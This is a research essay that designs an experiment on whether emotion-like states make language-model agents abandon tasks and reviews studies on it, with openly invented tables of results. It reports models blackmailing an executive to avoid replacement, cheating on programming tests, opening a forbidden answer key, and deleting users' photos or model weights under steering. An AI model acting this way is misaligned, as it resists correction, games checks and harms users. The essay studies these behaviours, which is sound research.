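In this invented example, a model regularly gives up points to avoid destroying records that have no copy. Researchers have it match a museum's invoices to payments. Partway through, a notice appears in the museum's system log that, that evening, a clean-up program will erase the only copy of a collection of recorded interviews. The notice is relevant to the model's concern for such records but not to the invoices.

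*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to time the interruption. The researchers let an agent work on a web task undisturbed and counted its actions, then replayed the run and inserted a message 60 per cent of the way through. They could then compare what followed with a matched run without a message. Their messages changed the task, for instance by adding a requirement, but the news about the recordings does not.

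Researchers can also interrupt a model while it is reasoning, as in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), but this requires access to the reasoning, which many commercial models don't provide.

After the news, the user asks the agent a short, unrelated question. Some steps later, the log reports that the museum has cancelled the erasure and made copies of the recordings, which the agent can open. Finally, the user tells the agent to carry on with the invoices. Researchers record the following:

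| Sign | What to record |
|---|---|
| Switching | Does the agent act on the recordings before finishing the invoice it was working on? |
| Delay | How many more actions and tokens does it need to finish the invoices than in the undisturbed run? |
| Variety of means | If it can't stop the clean-up program, does it copy the files or write to the curator? |
| Resumption | Does it go back to the recordings after answering the user's question? |
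| Neglected information | Does it miss a log entry about a new tax rate that affects the invoices? |
| Reward forgone | How many points does it lose by finishing late, when it knows the penalty? |
| Persistence | Does it go on acting on the recordings after opening the copies and finding them complete? |
| Response to instruction | When the user tells it to carry on with the invoices, does it do so, and does it stay with them? |

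Delay may show only in what the agent writes, so a test that counts only its actions could miss it. When Zou and colleagues added a requirement to a task, Claude Haiku 4.5 took almost the same number of actions on average but wrote about 1,700 more tokens.

Resumption also needs care. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) describes a test in which an agent carries out an inserted task and then has to return to the one it suspended. Here that would mean returning to the invoices, but a return to the recordings is the sign of control precedence.

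The tax entry tests for the narrowing of attention that Goldenberg and Gross say is missing. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reviews three prominent studies of states in language models that resemble pleasure, displeasure or emotion, and finds that none tested whether those states bias attention, as anxiety and pain do in people. A model may miss a log entry for many reasons, so the tax entry has to appear at the same point in every version of the experiment.

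Researchers should keep the whole sequence of actions, because a final score could hide most of these signs. In the gambling experiments of *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), induced anger made agents less sensitive to penalties, and in some set-ups they settled on a strategy sooner, but their long-run results didn't change consistently.

### Comparison runs

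If the agent leaves the invoices to save the recordings, researchers still need to know how readily it leaves the invoices for anything else. In a neutral version, the agent learns from an equally long and unexpected log entry that the clean-up program will rename the folders containing the recordings. Jhaveri and colleagues similarly matched each of their frustrating conversations with one that had the same task and number of turns. The renaming also has to be cancelled at the end, because earlier conversation tends to influence later behaviour whatever it was about. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports such carry-over in several kinds of model behaviour.

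In a second version, the prompt tells the agent to stop any renaming before it does anything else. The agent has no concern about folder names, so this version tests how it treats something that has priority only because the prompt says so. Zare recommends comparing a system that may have a lasting disposition with one that behaves the same way for a different reason. To do this, researchers can adjust the wording until the agent leaves the invoices to stop the renaming about as often as it does to stop the erasure.

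In a third version, researchers tell the agent that the museum and its recordings are fictional. A weaker response would fit both the law of apparent reality and ordinary planning. An equally strong response would be more useful, because it would suggest that the agent is reacting to the wording.

The last comparison needs a model without the concern. Researchers could train a copy until it no longer gave anything up for unique records but still matched invoices as well as the original. Such training may weaken other reactions too, so they should check that the copy still responds to news that affects another concern.

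### Telling the rival explanations apart

The agent may be following instructions. Developers often train models to protect users' data, and the agent could be applying a general rule like that. It might rank the rule above a request to carry on with the invoices while the recordings are in danger, so the tester should make the request only after they are safe. An agent that was only following instructions would then go back to the invoices and stay with them. If the agent agrees but returns to the recordings after matching two invoices, and does this more often than the agent that was given orders about renaming returns to the folders, instruction-following is a poor explanation.

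Sensible replanning is harder to exclude. The agent may judge that losing the interviews is worse than finishing the invoices late, and Moors would expect it to act on that judgment without any special emotional process. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) models emotion as a state-dependent change in the priority of competing goals, though it leaves out action tendencies and the course of an emotion over time. Under that definition, replanning and emotion are hardly competing explanations. Under Frijda's, the new priority should sometimes outlast the reasons for it. A planner should switch less often when the bonus for finishing on time is larger, and it should drop the matter once it has checked the copies. If the agent writes that the copies are complete and then reopens them several times when it could be earning points, that is evidence against replanning, because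 one more check might be prudent but a fifth is hard to justify.

The agent might also be imitating human text, which contains many stories about people who drop everything to save something irreplaceable and go on worrying afterwards. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), researchers kept the structure of a task the same but changed the story around it. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in agents' behaviour as their assigned personality did. The test should therefore use several stories, including a flat warehouse log that lists "unique items, no duplicates". If the agent keeps going back only when the story is moving, imitation is the better explanation.

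In another check, Jhaveri and colleagues gave a model and its retrained copies the same conversation history and compared what each did next. Researchers could do this here with the original model and the copy without the concern, starting from the moment the recordings are safe. If only the original goes back to the recordings, the shared text can't explain the difference. The original may still have learned its response from human writing, but that wouldn't disqualify it, since people learn some of their emotional responses from others too.

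The concern might also belong only to a character the model is playing. Williams proposes steering a model towards different characters, such as a philosopher and an estate agent, to see whether its apparent pleasures change with them. Researchers could test the concern for records in the same way. If it appeared with some characters but not others, they should not attribute it to the model as a whole.

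Finally, after hundreds of log entries, the agent may be confused about whether the erasure is still due. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports signs of this problem in agents that sometimes seemed not to distinguish a new announcement from an earlier one about the same file. The researchers tried labelling each announcement with the command it followed and telling the agent that every line described a different event. If such labels stop the agent from going back to the recordings, it was probably confused. Researchers can also ask a copy of the run whether the recordings are safe, which leaves the original undisturbed. If the copy says they are but the original keeps returning to them, confusion is unlikely.

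### An example with numbers

Suppose researchers make 200 runs of each version and get these invented results:

| Version | Leaves the invoices | Returns after finding the matter settled |
|---|---|---|
| News of erasure | 92 (46%) | 36 (18%) |
| Neutral news of renaming | 24 (12%) | 4 (2%) |
| Renaming, with orders to stop it | 94 (47%) | 6 (3%) |
| News of erasure, openly fictional | 50 (25%) | 8 (4%) |
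| News of erasure, model without the concern | 30 (15%) | 4 (2%) |

The agent leaves the invoices in 46 per cent of runs after the news of erasure and in 12 per cent after the neutral news, a difference of 34 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance from one experiment to another, is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.042

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±8 points, so the interval runs from 26 to 42.

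This calculation treats the runs as independent. But 200 runs of one museum story would show only how the model responds to that story. The researchers could instead write 20 stories for each version and run each story ten times. If runs of the same story have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 runs contain about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±14. The difference would still be clear, and using the same stories in both versions would usually make the comparison more precise.

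The agent therefore leaves its work more often after news of erasure than after other news. The model without the concern leaves the invoices in only 15 per cent of runs, which suggests that the concern contributes to the switch. But the agent with orders about renaming leaves them in 47 per cent of runs, even though it doesn't care about folder names. A concern that takes control, a sensible change of plan or a simple order can all produce a switch at this rate, and more runs would measure the rate more precisely without showing which of them caused it.

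### Why persistence decides more than the switch

These explanations predict different behaviour once the recordings are safe. The planner has achieved its aim and the agent under orders has nothing left to stop, so only control precedence gives a reason to expect the agent to keep returning to recordings that it knows are safe. In the invented results, the agent does so in 18 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent when it is under orders about renaming. This difference of 15 points, with an interval of about ±6, is less than half the difference in switching, but it is much better evidence of control precedence.

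If the agent had instead returned in only 7 of the 200 runs, it would still have left the invoices 46 per cent of the time. But a judge would have no reason to think it was doing more than ranking its goals sensibly.

Researchers should also measure how long the returns continue. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) defines recovery as the first turn at which an agent's simulated mood is positive again after its lowest point. To measure behaviour, researchers could count the steps between the agent's first successful check of the copies and its last action on the recordings. The log should contain no mention of the recordings during this period, because a reminder could set off a new response that looks like persistence.

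If the agent drops the matter as soon as the recordings are safe, that is weaker evidence against an emotion than returning to it would be for one, since a frightened mother also stops searching when she finds her child. In that case, the judge has to look at what the agent did while the recordings were still in danger. Suppose it decided to leave them to the curator, wrote that it would finish the invoices, and went back to the recordings three steps later although nothing had changed. A planner could have missed the tax entry, but it would have had no reason to abandon its own decision.

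## Applying the test to the evidence on language models

Researchers have run parts of the museum experiment separately, on different models. Some tested whether a model gives up reward. Others tested whether an emotion-like state changes what a model does, or measured how long such a state lasts. To judge each result, we need to know whether the effect arises from ordinary text or only when researchers alter the model's activations, and whether the model has taken up a rival aim or is only doing its task worse.

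### Points given up to avoid pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, borrowed a method from animal research. Such studies test, for example, whether an animal will put up with uncomfortable temperatures to get better food. The researchers told nine models to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In some versions, they added that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain, rated on a scale from 1 to 10. They ran each version 50 times. When the prompt didn't mention pain, all nine models chose 3 every time.

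Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 for the extra point when the pain was mild, and mostly gave up the point once the pain passed a certain level. For GPT-4o, each step up the pain scale cut the odds of choosing 3 to a fifth of what they had been. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. When Keeling and colleagues described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", which is hard to explain if it was avoiding pain.

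These models gave up a reward, but it was only one point, and the pain they avoided existed only in the prompt. They may have been predicting what a person would choose. They also seem to have been weighing one goal against another, as Moors would expect of any agent with two goals, since they gave up the point when the pain seemed to outweigh it. A trade-off can therefore be evidence of a preference without being evidence of control precedence. To show control precedence, a model would have to keep avoiding the pain after judging that the points were worth more. The task was also a single choice, so there was no ongoing activity for the pain to interrupt.

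Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, induced a state instead of describing one. They had seven models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". While a model wrote about one of the places, they steered it along a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant states. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose where to continue. The models tended to choose a place they had written about under positive steering, but the steering had also made those passages more cheerful, so the text alone could explain the preference.

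A second version removed this problem by keeping the text the same in every condition. The models wrote all the passages without steering, and Berg and Kaiser steered the models only while they reread the passages about one place. A language model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them when it processes later tokens, so only these stored results differed between conditions. Five of the seven models still leaned towards the place associated with positive steering and away from the one associated with negative steering, and the effect grew with the dose. The effect reversed when the question was which place to avoid.

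Stored results, as well as an agent's written record, can therefore carry an effect through a run. If the program keeps those results, steering can influence a choice several turns later without leaving a trace in the text.

However, the lasting effect seems to have been a value attached to the place, much like the stored expectation in the learning rule, rather than a state of readiness in the model. Steering the passages changed the model's own choice about as much when they described visits by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visits. Models also predicted that a newcomer who had visited neither place would share the preference. Neither place offered any reward, so the models gave nothing up by choosing one over the other.

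Berg and Kaiser came closer to testing readiness when they gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that removed the steering. The model used it in about 35 per cent of rounds with strong negative steering, 21 per cent with weaker negative steering, about 7 per cent with steering in random directions, and only 4 to 5 per cent with positive steering. It thus tended to end the negatively steered states in particular. But using the tool carried no penalty, and the model had no other task to neglect for it. If it had lost points each time, researchers could have seen how many it would give up to end the state.

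### Desperation in Claude

The best-known study of such states in a commercial model is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity characteristic of each emotion, which they called an emotion vector.

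The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level, changing nothing else in the message, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also predicted which of 64 activities the model preferred, and steering with the vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read an option increased its preference for that option.

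The researchers then used the scenario in which an email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, steering it towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent and increased cheating on programming tasks from 5 to 70 per cent. Steering towards "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating.

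These increases show that the vector can cause both behaviours, but only in the email assistant's case does a rival aim seem to interrupt the task, as control precedence requires. The assistant left its ordinary work to try to avoid being replaced. In the programming tasks, the model had to meet impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. It cheated by exploiting a pattern in the numbers used in the tests. Nothing interrupted the task, because the model was still trying to pass the tests. It gave up only the requirement that the program work in general, which resembles the disregard for other goals in Frijda's law of closure.

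Without steering, the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and was highest when the model considered cheating. It fell once the cheating solution passed. In the blackmail scenario, it returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. Anthropic describes the vectors as mainly local, meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to write rather than a lasting mood. If the model writes a story, they represent the character's emotions and may then return to representing the assistant's.

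A local vector does not rule out a lasting emotion, since the model could produce the same state again each time it attended to the bad news. But for the emotion to last, the state would have to return after the matter was settled, and in these examples it subsided.

One result also bears on Frijda's account of restraint. When the researchers reduced the activity of the "nervous" vector, blackmail became more common. This would be expected if a readiness to avoid trouble had been holding back a readiness to threaten the executive. However, the result shows only that nervousness can restrain the model, and reducing it may have made the model bolder about everything.

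### A rival aim or a breakdown

A strong injection can also damage a model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left a model's writing fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Someone who measured only task performance might mistake this incoherence for anger taking control. To tell the two apart, researchers need to check whether the model's actions still serve some aim and whether its other abilities are intact.

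Steering towards anger in the blackmail scenario is a borderline case. Moderate steering made Anthropic's model commit blackmail more often. Under strong steering, it revealed the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its leverage. Blackmail helps the model stay in place, while exposure mainly hurts the executive. By Frijda's criteria, the model may have switched from protecting itself to attacking him, even though this harmed its own interests, which would be a striking case of disregard for consequences. Or it may only have become worse at planning. Researchers could test this by blocking the message to the company. If the model then found another way to hurt the executive, a change of aim would be the better explanation.

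The pain direction that Ferrara injected raises the same problem. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a pain direction in 25 models and tested its effect on three Qwen models. They first trained the three models to stop answering every question about pain by denying that they could feel it. The models could press buttons that deleted the user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights. They pressed a harmful button in 51 to 94 per cent of trials when steered with the pain direction, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without steering.

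Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering with this direction mostly disrupts the avoidance of harm. It didn't cause a general breakdown, at least in the 32-billion-parameter model, which answered 69 per cent of factual questions correctly with steering and 68.5 per cent without. The models also pressed harmful buttons even when they gained nothing by it, so they weren't clearly trying to escape the pain.

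Disruption can't be the whole explanation, though. If steering had only removed the model's preference against harm, the model should have chosen a harmful deletion over a harmless one about half the time, but the steered 32-billion-parameter model did so in 94 per cent of trials. Perhaps it was acting in keeping with what it wrote, since the same direction makes models describe themselves as worthless and as failures. In that case, it would have an aim of some kind, but not the one we would expect of an animal in pain. Researchers would need to know whether it kept choosing harm across different tasks and when that meant giving up something it otherwise preferred.

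Ordinary conversations affect this direction too. Across the 25 models, the reading was higher than in neutral conversations when users repeatedly rejected the model's work or tried to make it doubt itself, and lower when users described their own suffering. But Jhaveri and colleagues note that such conversations never led the model to take the harmful option; only steering did. Events in a conversation could therefore produce something like the state without producing the behaviour.

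### Gemma under repeated rejection

The clearest effects without steering come from Google's Gemma models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) asked nine models questions and rejected their answers over several turns, often just asking them to try again. Many of the questions were number puzzles with no solution. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10.

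Over eight turns, the average rating for Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations reached a rating of 5 or more, compared with less than 1 per cent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Some responses were full of apologies, and others deteriorated into capital letters and crying faces.

Jhaveri and colleagues list worse task performance as an effect of this distress. An unsolvable puzzle is a poor measure of that, because a calm model would fail it too. The incoherent replies do show deterioration, but not a rival aim. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Flash announced that it would no longer respond to messages telling it that it was wrong. This comes closer to showing a rival aim, because the model seems ready to reject the user's demands, though one reply can't show how lasting or general that readiness is.

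Soligo and colleagues removed most of Gemma's distress by training it on only 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles. Each pair had one calm response and one frustrated one, and Gemma was trained to prefer the calm one. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent, including on questions unlike the puzzles, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Internal measures of emotion also fell, so the training changed more than Gemma's choice of words.

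The state could have been an emotion even though it was easily removed, since people can also learn to stay calm when someone criticises them. The result does show that the model can keep trying to solve problems without the distress, so its effort alone is not evidence of an emotion. The training also did little to help the model recover. When the researchers had it continue an extremely frustrated response, 38 per cent of its continuations were still highly frustrated. This looks like persistence, but a model that predicts text would also tend to continue a frustrated response in the same tone.

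Jhaveri and colleagues then asked whether rejection changes what Gemma 3 27B does as well as what it writes. In matched conversations about ordinary requests, its average frustration rating was 4.58 after four rejections and 0.33 without them. When the user then asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator, the frustration almost disappeared, although the model's own ratings of its negative feelings stayed higher.

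In a second experiment, the model received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had an opportunity to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement or giving up. It misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases after seven rejections and 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

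This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary series of events, with no steering, can make a model break a rule it would otherwise keep. It is weaker evidence of control precedence, because using the answer key still serves the model's original aim of giving an acceptable answer, and only its means have changed. A planner without emotions might do the same after concluding that honest attempts were hopeless.

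The model's internal state adds something to that explanation. Among conversations with the same number of rejections, those with higher internal readings of frustration were more likely to end in misbehaviour. A rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 57 per cent. The frustration another model detected in Gemma's replies did not predict misbehaviour, so an observer who relied on Gemma's words would have missed the connection.

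Jhaveri and colleagues could not show that the internal state caused the rule-breaking. When they steered the model towards desperation, it misbehaved slightly less, and steering it in a random direction had about the same effect. They point out that their steering was weak. The effect of the rejections also did not carry over to another task, since the model was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors afterwards.

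Evidence of narrowed attention is scarcer. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes "panic" in a model playing Pokémon. When its team was in danger, the model's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and it sometimes stopped using a route-finding tool that was still available. To tell whether the danger caused this lapse, we would need to know how often the model neglected the tool when its team was safe.

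### What newer models add

Most of these models are much weaker than the best current ones, which may have steadier preferences or may have learned to show less distress. Developers do look for emotion-like states in newer models. Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, summarized in *Section 5*, combined interviews with the model, tests of its task preferences, monitoring of its apparent emotions during use, and probes of its internal activity. The assessment found that the model's expressed preferences correlated with its internal representations of emotion.

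Probe readings can depend on who seems to be asking. The commentary *fable and mythos model welfare* reports that Claude Mythos 5 showed more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when a question began by saying it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The model may have been responding to the friendly introduction or to the audience, so one reading is weak evidence of its usual state. An interview also gives the model no other task for the state to interrupt, so researchers testing for control precedence would have to take such readings while the model was working on something else.

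### Two readings of the evidence

The table compares the studies on four of the signs from the museum experiment. A dash means the results described above have no clear bearing on that sign.

| Study | Does the effect need steering? | Rival aim takes over | Persists after its cause | Narrowed attention | Gives something up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeling and colleagues | No | — | — | — | Yes, one point |
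| Berg and Kaiser | Yes | In part: one model removes a negative state | Yes, as a preference for a place | — | No |
| Anthropic | For the large increases | Perhaps, in blackmail | No, the vector subsides | — | Perhaps, its leverage under strong anger |
| Tagliabue and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | — | — | Perhaps, its own weights |
| Soligo and colleagues | No | Perhaps, in one refusal | Perhaps, within a reply | — | — |
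| Jhaveri and colleagues | No | No, it breaks a rule for the same aim | Mostly not | — | — |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 report | No | — | — | Perhaps | — |

A sceptic can point out that no row contains a clear case of control precedence, and that the largest effects depend on steering. Steering doesn't show what causes a model's behaviour in ordinary use, just as making a patient's leg kick by stimulating a nerve doesn't show what makes the patient kick in daily life. Effects that arise without steering are smaller or have a simpler explanation, such as weighing one goal against another or continuing a frustrated text in the same tone. Goldenberg and Gross could add that the attention column contains only an anecdote.

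The evidence can be read more favourably, because the parts exist even if no study has found them together. Rejection and danger change a model's internal state without any steering. In Gemma, that state predicts rule-breaking better than the model's words do, and in Claude, changing such a state changes behaviour. Steering towards calm reduced blackmail below its rate without steering, which suggests that the model's ordinary state contributed to the behaviour, although calm might also discourage blackmail whatever the model's ordinary state. Many of the dashes also reflect what the experiments set out to measure. For example, an experiment can't find that an emotion interrupts a second task if it never gives the model one.

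The favourable reading justifies further tests, but the sceptic's verdict is right for now. We can say that some models have states that respond to events and can alter what the models do. Nobody has yet shown that such a state takes a model away from its task, keeps it away despite known drawbacks and draws it back once there is nothing left to achieve.

A small change to the experiment on Gemma could test the last of these. After seven rejections, the user could explain that the puzzle had no solution, accept the model's work and offer points for an unrelated task. The model would still have access to the puzzle and the answer key. If it kept reopening them while the points ran out, and did so more often than after seven neutral replies, the rejections would have caused behavior that neither the user's request nor a sensible plan could explain.
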